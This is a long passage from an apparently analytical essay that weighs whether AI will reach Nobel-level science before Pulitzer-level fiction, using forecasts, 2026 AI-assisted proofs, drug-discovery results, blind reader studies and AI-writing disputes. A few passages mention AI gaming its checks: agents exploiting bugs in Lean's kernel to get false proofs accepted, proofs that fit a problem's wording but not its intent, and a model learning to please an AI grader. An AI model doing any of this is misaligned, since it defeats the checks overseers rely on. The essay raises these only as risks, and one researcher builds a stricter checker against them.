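How these questions resolve depends heavily on who has to receive the prize. Metaculus' related question *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize*, which covered the years up to 2029, resolved as "yes" after Hassabis and Jumper won. The question about an AI winning was still open a year later, because an AI-assisted discovery wasn't enough to settle it.

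Traders on a small play-money market, *AI: Major scientific discovery by 2030*, were far more confident, putting the chance of Nobel-worthy work by 2030 at 86% in October 2025. The market's rules exclude an "obscure theorem" but leave unclear how much of the work AI must do, and traders had discussed whether AlphaFold would count. If it does, the event had already happened, and the 86% mostly reflects doubt about how the market's creator would rule. The figure therefore isn't directly comparable with Metaculus's 25%.

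### Metaculus on AI writing

Metaculus users have also forecast several milestones in writing and film, which Metaculus' *When will the New York Times publish an article that it claims* (2024) or acknowledges is entirely AI-written lists alongside its own forecast. In November 2025 its 15 forecasters gave a 49% chance that such an article would appear in 2026 or 2027. The related questions had these forecasts:

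- The median date for an AI-written paper in one of the top 50 scientific journals was February 2028.
- The median date for a critically acclaimed feature film made wholly by AI was January 2031.
- There was a 25% chance that by 2050 AI would be the main writer of at least a quarter of the novels that reach number one on the New York Times bestseller list.

Of these milestones, the film is closest to a Pulitzer-level book, because critics would judge its quality and AI would have to make all of it. Its median date is almost ten years before that of the AI Nobel. This gap adds less than it seems to the evidence that the arts will come first, because the film needs only good reviews, while the Nobel requires a committee to honour a machine, probably after a long award delay. If the forecasters had dated the discovery instead of the prize, much of the gap might have disappeared.

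The forecast for novels sounds more pessimistic, mainly because its criterion is very demanding. One AI-written bestseller would satisfy the task in Grace's surveys, but this forecast requires AI to write a quarter of all number-one bestsellers. Publishers would also have to be willing to sell those books, and readers to buy them. A forecaster could think that AI will write a novel of Pulitzer quality by 2030 and still agree with the 25% forecast.

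## The case that science comes first

The AI researchers who answered Grace's surveys expected AI to write a bestseller years before it could prove publishable theorems. The results of 2026 make the opposite order look much more plausible. The argument that science will come first has four premises:

- AI learns fastest on checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose answers a computer can test automatically, and science offers far more of them than literature.
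- People judge a discovery by whether it is true, not by who made it.
- AI companies invest most heavily in mathematics, programming and research.
- A human partner can supply any steps that the AI can't manage.

Different people hold different parts of this argument. Amodei is most confident about tasks that computers can check, and Clark about sciences where AI can learn from its own experiments. The fourth premise is based on Rodriques's expectation that AI will start as an assistant.

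### Learning from answers a computer can check

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Suppose the task is to find a factor of 391 other than 1 and 391. The model makes eight attempts, writing out its reasoning each time, and a short program checks each answer by division. Two attempts end in 17 or 23, the correct answers, and receive a reward of 1. The other six receive 0. One common method subtracts the average reward, 0.25, from each attempt's reward, which gives the successes 0.75 and the failures -0.25. The training software then adjusts the model to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. After many rounds, the model might succeed six times in eight. Nobody has to show it how to factor numbers, and a computer can generate and check millions of these problems.

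A checker is also useful after training. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a hard problem on each attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of solving the problem at least once in 5,000 independent attempts, and the checker will find the attempt that worked.

A novel offers no such signal, because no program can reliably tell whether a book is good. Making 5,000 attempts doesn't help much if nobody can find the best one. Human readers can judge novels, but at ten hours each, 1,000 attempts would take one reader about five years of full-time work, and other readers might disagree. Another AI model could grade the novels in minutes, but the model writing them would then learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, which may not be what a Pulitzer jury prefers.

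The method has a limit in science too. If all eight attempts fail, every attempt scores exactly average and the model learns nothing. So a model can't learn to make great discoveries just by attempting them. It has to train on easier problems and transfer the skill to harder ones.

Lean, a program introduced in 2013, is the usual checker for mathematical proofs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how Lean saves mathematicians from rechecking their work by hand. The mathematician, or an AI model, writes the proof as code, and a small core program called the kernel tests every step against fixed logical rules. If the kernel accepts the proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, however the author came up with the proof.

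This only works if the model can't get a false proof past the checker. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, says he has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. He still thought the risk worth removing, so he built a second checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof.

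### Authorship, investment and human help

A theorem is true whoever proved it, and a drug works whoever thought of it, but readers may value a novel partly because a person wrote it. Gajos, for example, reads novels partly to engage with another person. A jury might think less of a novel on learning that a machine wrote it, but chemists could test a machine's proposed reaction by running it. This supports the case for science if the milestone is work of prize-winning calibre, but less so if it is the award itself, because the Nobel committees give the science prizes to people.

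The evidence on investment is indirect, because AI companies don't generally publish their spending by subject. But OpenAI ran 10,000 AI agents on a single problem in fluid mechanics in September 2026, which suggests how much it will spend on a famous theorem. AI companies also have a commercial motive to invest in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, points out that hard mathematics resembles the work needed to make AI models more capable. A company that improves its model's mathematics may therefore speed up its own research, while a model that writes great novels would be much less useful to it.

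Of the four premises, human help is the weakest reason to expect science to come first. A scientist can choose the problem, run the experiments, notice mistakes and accept the prize, but a novelist can also choose the subject, repair the plot and rewrite the bad chapters. Human help favours science only if the forecast allows such help for the discovery and not for the book.

### The shorter proofs of 2026

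If the checkable-task argument is right, AI should have made its fastest progress in mathematics, and in 2026 it solved several problems that people had tried to solve for decades without success.

The run began on 20 May, when OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart, given a fixed number of points in a plane. In 1946 he conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that it can grow faster than that. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof by reading it, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

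By July, someone working with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, which move each point in a space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can always undo the first. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Checking it only requires calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. Problems like this, whose answers are hard to find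 but easy to check, are ideal for the method described above.

In November OpenAI settled how fast a computer can multiply two large matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ steps for n-by-n matrices, and decades of human work had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI's AI-generated proof shows that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 8. Andreas Maier, who writes a newsletter on AI, describes the checks in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved it independently. The November paper added the proof that no method can do better, with the exponent formalized in Lean.

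On the same day, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in optimization. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026). One solution is an efficient algorithm for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under limits such as budgets and capacities. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm takes doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional solid. The Hirsch disproof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

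People had posed all these problems, most of them decades earlier, and much of the other human work was checking and explaining the answers. A strict definition of AI-authored work might count choosing the problem as human involvement. But mathematicians don't usually share credit for a proof with whoever first asked the question.

### The Riemann hypothesis

People played a larger part in the most famous result of the year. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. This claim, the Riemann hypothesis, limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value, and thousands of published results assume it.

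AI progress on the Riemann hypothesis was very fast. In August 2026 Anthropic's Claude failed to prove it but made significant progress on a related problem, as Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. By October AI had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement about where the zeros can lie. Human experts had already worked through that proof when Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

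According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge decided where to look, starting in a simpler area of mathematics and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. But *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that he credits Claude with the decisive idea. An older method had settled a similar problem about curves with polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, and Claude suggested imitating the method with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. The work took about six weeks, and Alpöge says he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

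He didn't publish an ordinary paper, because the version in prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. He released 17 million lines of Lean code instead. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four tests:

- The statement in the library really is the Riemann hypothesis, as experts had confirmed.
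- The code compiles, which dozens of people reported independently.
- The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in the library, according to two separate comparison tools.
- Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accept the proof.

Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran many of the checks using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. According to Williams, mathematicians were still working through it in late November, when the far longer AI proof had already passed its checks.

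The drawback of this speed is that nobody can yet explain the Riemann proof from beginning to end. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that the AI proofs don't qualify. Their objection applies equally to human proofs that nobody can follow, and the problem may be fixable. Experts have explained the quasi-Riemann proof, and Alpöge expects the argument for the full hypothesis to become much simpler.

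Credit for the proof is harder to assign. Alpöge chose the problem and guided the search, so the proof fits the definition of AI-assisted work. But Breitner calls it "AI-written", which is also reasonable, because the main idea came from the machine and Alpöge can't yet follow the argument it wrote. Anyone betting on an AI-authored discovery should decide in advance how to score a case like this.

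### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for settling whether smooth solutions always exist in three dimensions or can "blow up", so that the speed of the flow becomes infinite at some point. This question is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, like the Riemann hypothesis.

People developed the approach that led to OpenAI's answer. Over several years, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to cause a blow-up by applying a carefully chosen outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge extended it, relying heavily on AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 7 September 2026 they released a proof of blow-up for the simpler equations of a fluid without friction. Tao (2026) called this "a remarkable achievement" and noted that the arguments contained significant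 AI input and that the authors had formalized them in Lean.

OpenAI announced the full Navier–Stokes result the following day. Its mathematicians had directed 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). According to the company's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI staff heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems, and they launched agents on all the open ones. OpenAI says the agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, and that translating it into Lean and verifying it took another 17 hours.

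Buckmaster has questioned whether OpenAI's model learned from the drafts that he and Alpöge had put into the company's software. OpenAI has denied all the allegations about the proof's origins, Howlett reported in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The dispute affects how much of the work can be credited to the machine. Even by OpenAI's account, the agents started after a rumour that the problem was solvable and built on a human strategy.

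The proof is correct, but it solves an easier problem than the one most experts wanted solved. The official problem allows for an outside force, and OpenAI's proof needs a very contrived one. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre, who accepts that OpenAI has settled the Clay Institute's version but says that "the most important problem is unsolved". On 17 September three other mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without such a force.

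On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper, again written with AI's help, that gives a blow-up with no outside force. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they had not released the key numerical calculation by the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the $1 million prize, had said on 11 September in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled", and called its process for evaluating the work and assigning credit "deliberately unhurried".

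The case exposes a weakness in the checkable-task argument. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement captures the problem people care about. A system that searches for anything the checker will accept may find an answer that fits the wording without solving the intended problem. The risk is probably greater in the natural sciences, where researchers have rarely stated a problem as precisely as the Clay Institute did.

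### From mathematics to a Nobel Prize

Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so none of these results can win one as mathematics. A forecaster who counts any discovery of comparable importance could say that AI reached the milestone with the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, at least with human help, but one who counts only physics, chemistry or medicine needs further evidence.

Alpöge believes that the progress will spread. He wrote that what he saw while working on the proof was "one dawn across science of something far greater", as Dupré (2026) reports in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. Williams also takes seriously the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding.

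Natural scientists can also check their ideas with experiments, but experiments are slow and expensive. A laboratory can't test 5,000 candidate drugs on patients and keep the one that works. A theory also usually needs experimental confirmation before it wins the Nobel Prize in Physics. Peter Higgs and François Englert published their work on the origin of particle masses in 1964 but didn't win until 2013, the year after physicists at CERN announced the discovery of the particle Higgs had predicted.

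AI has nevertheless contributed to discoveries that people then confirmed by experiment. In biology, one of the most autonomous examples comes from FutureHouse, Rodriques's laboratory. *Robin* (Ghareeb et al., 2025) describes an AI system of the same name that looked for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The system proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, chose drugs to test and analysed the results, while people carried out the experiments. The best candidate was ripasudil, which doctors already used for glaucoma. It worked in cells in a dish, but that is still far from showing that it preserves patients' sight.

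A drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, has got further, to a trial in patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres. This is better evidence than a result in cells, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. People also did years of work between the AI's suggestions and the trial.

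AI has designed substances that worked when chemists made and tested them. Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design*, synthesized 24 compounds proposed with AI, seven of which killed bacteria selectively. In mice, one compound reduced gonorrhoea infection and another reduced infection with a drug-resistant staphylococcus. Zeni and colleagues (2025), in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, used AI to propose materials with a particular resistance to compression. They made one, and its measured resistance was within 20% of the target. In both studies, people chose the goal and selected which designs to make.

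The best-known example in physics is a calculation about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together. In *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) studied how gluons interact in a case that physicists had generally assumed to contribute nothing. They worked out the simplest examples by hand, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 suggested a general formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it. The researchers checked the proof themselves, but no experiment has confirmed the result, so the evidence for it is more like that for the theorems than for the drugs.

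Of these five results, the lung drug seems the most likely to matter to many people, but it would first have to succeed in much larger trials. None is yet comparable to AlphaFold, which was already a standard tool when its developers won the Nobel. The five results are good evidence that AI can now contribute at most stages of research, but weaker evidence that it will soon make a great discovery alone.

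### Picking out what matters

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a reason to doubt that the remaining gap will close quickly. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

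These are serious faults in a scientist. Someone who can't tell which of twenty results is important may make a great discovery and overlook it. The models' results also fit the checkable-task argument, since in 2026 they did best where a computer could mark the answer and fell short at Epoch AI, where people had to. If Nobel-level science depends on judgement that only people can mark, it has more in common with a novel than the case for science coming first assumes.

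Supporters of that argument can reply that great problems are often known to be important before anyone solves them. Everyone knew that the Riemann hypothesis mattered, so Claude didn't have to work that out. Biology and physics also have famous open problems, such as how to stop Alzheimer's disease or make a material that conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature. If a system solved one of these, its human partners would recognize the achievement even if the system didn't. They could also tell it to discard its first attempt and try again. Epoch AI's tasks are a narrow sample of research, and a model that falls short on all of them could still have one excellent idea about a disease.

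The reply is convincing for AI-assisted discoveries that answer a known question, but much less so for AI-authored discoveries, where no human partner can notice what the AI missed, or for discoveries nobody was looking for. Alexander Fleming, for example, shared the 1945 Nobel Prize in medicine for penicillin, which he found because he noticed that mould had killed the bacteria on a dish he might easily have thrown away.

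## The case that literature comes first

The argument that AI will produce a Pulitzer-level book before it makes a Nobel-level discovery starts with what each requires. A novelist only has to write, which is what language models do, while most natural scientists have to wait for experiments to confirm a discovery.

### From words to a prize

Leslie (2023), in *When will an AI win the Booker?*, imagined a machine winning Britain's best-known fiction prize in 2040, then joked that 2030 was more realistic. He reasoned that novels are made of words, and language models learn which words tend to follow which. An author's voice is also a pattern, so a model that had read all of Kazuo Ishiguro's novels could learn to imitate his plain style and his narrators who struggle to communicate. It could also combine several writers' habits into something that felt new. A novel is complete once a model has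 written it, whereas a drug that a model proposes still has to be made and tested.

The rest of the argument is that the way prizes work favors literature. A jury judges the submitted book, so a novel written by a machine can compete under a person's name. That person has to meet the Pulitzer's residency rule but doesn't need a laboratory or a reputation. The Pulitzer comes within sixteen months of publication, while a Nobel usually takes years. Until the 2027 prizes, people entering a book didn't have to mention AI.

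Undisclosed AI books are reaching readers. The novelist Coral Hart told the Guardian that she had written 370 novels with AI since 2025, under 21 pen names, and she advises other authors not to disclose that they use it. Her remarks appear in Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel as Coral Hart urges authors to keep AI use quiet* (2026), on the site of a company that sells AI writing software. They show how easy it is to publish such books, but they aren't evidence that any of the 370 is good.

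Speed and secrecy matter only if the milestone is winning the award. If the milestone is a book of Pulitzer calibre, what matters is how well machines write, and on this Leslie doubted his own argument. He thought that models produce blurred copies of human writing, and that a system that has never walked barefoot on grass can't describe it as well as someone who has. If either objection is right, good readers will prefer the human text even when they don't know who wrote it.

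### Readers who didn't know the source

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, tested this on short passages. They asked graduates of leading American creative writing programmes to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors, following detailed instructions about content. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task.

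Readers then saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side, without being told which was which. They chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style. The judges were 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers. Together they made 10,920 judgements.

The researchers tried two kinds of AI writing. Prompted models were given only instructions and examples. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on a single author's complete works each time. The table shows roughly how often readers chose the AI passage.

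| Readers and question | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

The percentages for fine-tuned AI come from the paper, and those for prompted AI are calculated from its odds ratios. Odds ratios can make results sound more dramatic than they are. For example, the paper gives an odds ratio of 1.87 for the trained writers' view of quality after fine-tuning. If readers choose AI 58% of the time, the odds are 58/42, or about 1.4, for AI and 42/58, or about 0.7, for the human passage. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.9, even though AI was chosen in only 58 of 100 comparisons.

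A Pulitzer jury probably resembles the trained writers more than the general readers. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about quality, so their average preference is a poor guide to what any small panel would choose. The trained writers agreed much more often. They clearly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models, but they preferred passages from fine-tuned models to the human ones.

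Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute part of the change to clichés, which made the prompted passages less appealing to trained writers. They quote Vauhini Vara, a Pulitzer finalist for fiction, who calls ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Fine-tuning removed most of the detectable quirks. The fine-tuning result also weakens Leslie's first objection, because the trained writers usually thought the fine-tuned model came closer to the author's style than a skilled human imitator did.

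But the human passages were imitations by other writers. The machine's passages were never compared with Marilynne Robinson's or Salman Rushdie's own writing, though both were among the 50 authors imitated. People also specified the content of each passage. A 58% success rate against trained imitators is a long way from writing the best of the 230 or so books in a Pulitzer category. The models date from 2024, though, and newer ones may well do better.

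### Prizes that openly accepted AI

The most reliable information about how writers used AI comes from the prizes that welcomed it. Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists many of them, including Japan's Hoshi Shinichi Award for short science fiction. The organizers counted 491 of the 2,107 entries in its 2026 round, or 23%, as partly created by AI. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI.

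If AI made no difference to an entry's chances, the probability that at least three of the four winners had used it would be only about 4%. This is weak evidence that AI helps, because keen writers may also be more likely to try new tools. The winners used AI in very different ways. The top story, *Genome Tower*, apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. Rino Takinouchi, who won a lesser award, started from material written by ChatGPT, then fixed its logic, changed the ending and added a scientific theme.

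An earlier Hoshi winner, Kamome Ashizawa, made 101 stories with AI in three weeks for the 2022 round. The winning story was mostly Ashizawa's own writing, while the other hundred were mostly machine-generated. Models have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence of what they could win now.

Nikkei's Hoshi Shinichi Award has accepted entries from non-humans since it began in 2013. It will end after the current round. The organizers say in *日経「星新一賞」今期で終了のお知らせ* (2026) that it has fulfilled its original purpose to some extent.

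A largely machine-written book won Slovakia's annual award for the best original book of poetry in 2021, according to Yu. Zuzana Husárová and Ľubomír Panák trained GPT-2, a language model that was primitive by today's standards, on 2,108 Slovak works. They selected and lightly edited its poems and published them under the name Liza Gennart. The project was public, so the judges may have been rewarding the experiment as well as the poems. Choosing the poems was also creative work, so a strict definition of AI-authored writing might exclude the book.

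### Winners who confirmed using AI

Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, Japan's best-known award for new literary writers, in January 2024 with *Sympathy Tower Tokyo*. She first guessed that about 5% of the novel involved ChatGPT, but later revised this to about one page of 143, where she had consulted ChatGPT's answers while writing an AI character's lines. She kept the prize. Her win came nine months before the AlphaFold Nobel, but ChatGPT contributed much less to her novel than AlphaFold's predictions did to biology.

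The Nobel-winning novelist Olga Tokarczuk said in an interview, quoted in Defector's *The Written Word Is Having A Rough Week* (2026), that she had asked an AI model what songs her characters would have danced to and that she often asks it how to develop an idea. If she does this, some American novelists of similar standing probably do too. An AI-assisted book of Pulitzer calibre may therefore already exist, though nobody can identify one.

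Machines did far more of the work in two other confirmed cases on Yu's list:

- In 2023 Shen Yang, a Chinese entrant, used AI to generate a whole science fiction story, including its title and its author's pen name, over 66 rounds of prompting. The organizer knew, but the judges didn't, and they gave it second prize. The standard was modest. Eighteen stories shared second prize, and 90 of about 200 entries won something.
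- In 2025 a fantasy serial won both the grand prize and the readers' prize in a contest run by AlphaPolis, a Japanese publisher. Its author said that generative AI had produced the large majority of it. AlphaPolis cancelled the print edition and a planned comic.

The AlphaPolis serial is the clearest example of a long, mostly machine-written story that readers liked. It fits Gajos's expectation that AI would manage formulaic genres before more ambitious fiction, and it fits the blind test, in which general readers were much easier to please than trained writers.

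### What an AI-text detector can show

In the disputed cases, the first evidence usually comes from a detector, a program trained on human and AI writing that scores how closely a new text resembles each. The user decides how high the score must be for the text to count as AI-written.

Chakrabarty and colleagues ran two leading detectors on their passages. Pangram recognized 97% of the prompted AI writing and GPTZero recognized 91%, and neither wrongly flagged a human passage at the chosen threshold. On writing from the fine-tuned models, Pangram's rate fell to 3% and GPTZero's to zero.

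Suppose a contest has 1,000 entries, 200 of them written by prompted AI, and a detector catches 97% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the human entries. It flags 194 AI entries and 8 human ones, so a flagged entry is 96% likely to be AI. If only ten entrants used AI, the detector flags about ten entries of each kind, and a flagged entry is about equally likely to be AI or human. If the 200 entrants had fine-tuned their models, the detector would catch six of their entries and still wrongly flag eight human ones. Passing the detector would then be almost no evidence that a human wrote the entry.

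It's also impossible to tell from a high score what the AI did. One writer might ask a model for a whole chapter, while another might write the chapter and then ask a model to polish every sentence. The final wording could look much the same, but the first chapter would be largely AI-authored and the second AI-assisted. Agreement among several detectors isn't independent proof either, because they may have learned from similar examples and make the same mistakes.

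The known cases are a poor sample because detectors are best at finding writers who used AI carelessly, and the most skilful users probably go undetected.

### The accused short stories

Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" won the Caribbean regional award in the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize and appeared in the literary magazine Granta. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, then said it appeared to be AI-written. He had used a detector that, he noted, misses AI text more often than it wrongly flags human writing. The Commonwealth Foundation began a review. Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, consulted Claude about the story and quoted its analysis at length, although a chatbot's opinion is weaker evidence than the score of a detector with a known error rate. When Defector covered the case, nobody had managed to reach Nazir for comment.

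The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", a story by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, the winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing. Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's experiences. The organizers opened a review but, according to Yu, had announced no finding by 21 October.

For now, a forecaster shouldn't count either story as a machine success. Even if AI wrote both, they would show only that it can impress the judges of a short story prize, and if it wrote neither, the cases would be evidence about detectors and suspicion.

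### The novel on the Goncourt longlist

The most important case of 2026 is a full-length literary novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was that or die"), by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien. Grasset published it in France on 19 August. Two weeks later it made the 16-novel first list for the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize, and the next day it made the list for the Renaudot (Le Nouvelliste, 2026). The Femina jury added it to its selection on 8 September (Joseph, *Thélyson Orélien Named to the Prix Femina and Prix Femina des Lycéens Selections*, 2026). It also won the novel prize of the bookselling chain Fnac, whose magazine published Muratore's interview with Orélien, *Thélyson Orélien, gagnant du Prix Roman Fnac* (2026), on 21 September.

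The accusations began when an anonymous account on X said that AI had written almost the entire novel. A Pangram analysis supported this claim. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that Pangram's developer had no doubt the text contained AI writing but acknowledged that the result was statistical and carried some uncertainty. Orélien denied the accusation. On 23 September both of his publishers still supported him, and 24matins' *Prix Fnac 2026* (2026) described the detectors as clearly contradicting each other.

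Two days later the Goncourt academy removed the book, saying it was in all likelihood "very largely the product of an artificial intelligence". Boursorama's *Thélyson Orélien sorti de la sélection du Goncourt après les accusations* (2026) notes that Orélien was also accused of plagiarism. In October the academy's president, Philippe Claudel, said that everything had pointed to the same conclusion whichever detector was used, according to RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with the earlier report, unless the academy ran different tests.

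Better evidence came from the novel's Canadian publisher, Boréal. It collected the working drafts and commissioned an outside analysis, which found traces of AI tags in the metadata of some files (the stored information about how a file was made). On 21 October Boréal announced that AI had been used in the writing process, although Orélien had repeatedly assured the company otherwise. It would not reprint the novel or publish any more of his books. Ndongo reports in *Les Éditions du Boréal rompent leurs liens avec Thélyson Orélien* that the publisher still didn't know how much AI had been used.

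Legouge (2026), in *Cette fois, il ne s’agit plus d’un score*, notes that the tags are a new kind of evidence but don't show what the AI did. It might have drafted whole scenes or only checked the grammar. Some of the coverage blurred this distinction. In the headline of Euronews' *Thélyson Orélien row* (2026), the publisher says AI was used "to write" the novel, which many readers would take to mean that a machine wrote it. Orélien replied the next day that he had written the book himself (RTL, *Le livre a été écrit par moi*, 2026).

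Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, defends him on different grounds, arguing that critics confused old, documented plagiarism with the claim that AI wrote the novel, and that people are too quick to suspect a Black writer of fraud. The metadata weaken her defence on whether he used AI at all. But the academy acted almost a month before Boréal announced the metadata, and its claim that the book was "very largely" machine-made remains unproven.

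How much this case supports the argument for literature depends on how much of the novel AI wrote. If AI wrote most of it, then AI has already produced a book that three major juries longlisted and a fourth rewarded, but if AI corrected some sentences, the novel is comparable to Kudan's. Boréal has said that there may never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026).

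It also tests the premise that juries read only the text. Before the accusations, the Goncourt juror Pierre Assouline called the novel a textbook case of a book whose legend precedes it, in *Le choc Thélyson Orélien* (2026). Jurors hear about a book's reputation and its author's life, and these may affect how they read it. Franceinfo's *Je l'ai beaucoup aimé, j'assume de le proposer* reports that some booksellers kept recommending the novel after the scandal, so at least a few professional readers judged it separately from the dispute.

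### From a passage to a Pulitzer-level book

A 100,000-word novel is about 220 times as long as the passages in the blind test. If each 450-word passage has a 99% chance of being free of serious faults, and the faults occur independently, the whole novel has an 11% chance of having none. An editor can repair a fault only after somebody notices it.

Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models could not yet sustain quality, plot and theme over thousands of words without human help, though they expected this to change. Length alone is no longer the obstacle, since the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of code, far more than any novel. But Lean could check each step of that proof. In a novel, a second model can look for contradictory dates, but is much less reliable at judging whether a character's change of heart in chapter 20 is believable.

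Some publishers think they can see the difficulty in the manuscripts they receive. The Japanese publisher Hayakawa had 1,012 entries for its 2026 science fiction contest, up from about 400 in a normal year, and a staff member guessed that at least two or three in ten used AI. In suspicious entries, the style suddenly gets smoother in the second half and the blank lines between paragraphs disappear, according to iNews24's *AI가 쓴 소설 쏟아져* (2026), a Korean summary of Nikkei's reporting. This is only an impression, and staff looking for these signs would miss AI use by anyone who tidied up the text.

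Sameness is a subtler problem. A phrase that seems fresh in one passage becomes tiresome when it recurs on every page, so a 450-word test may overstate how well a machine writes. Earlier research that Chakrabarty's team cites found that stories written with AI resemble one another more than stories written without it. Fine-tuning reduces clichés by making the model imitate an existing author, but a jury may have little interest in an imitation of a past winner.

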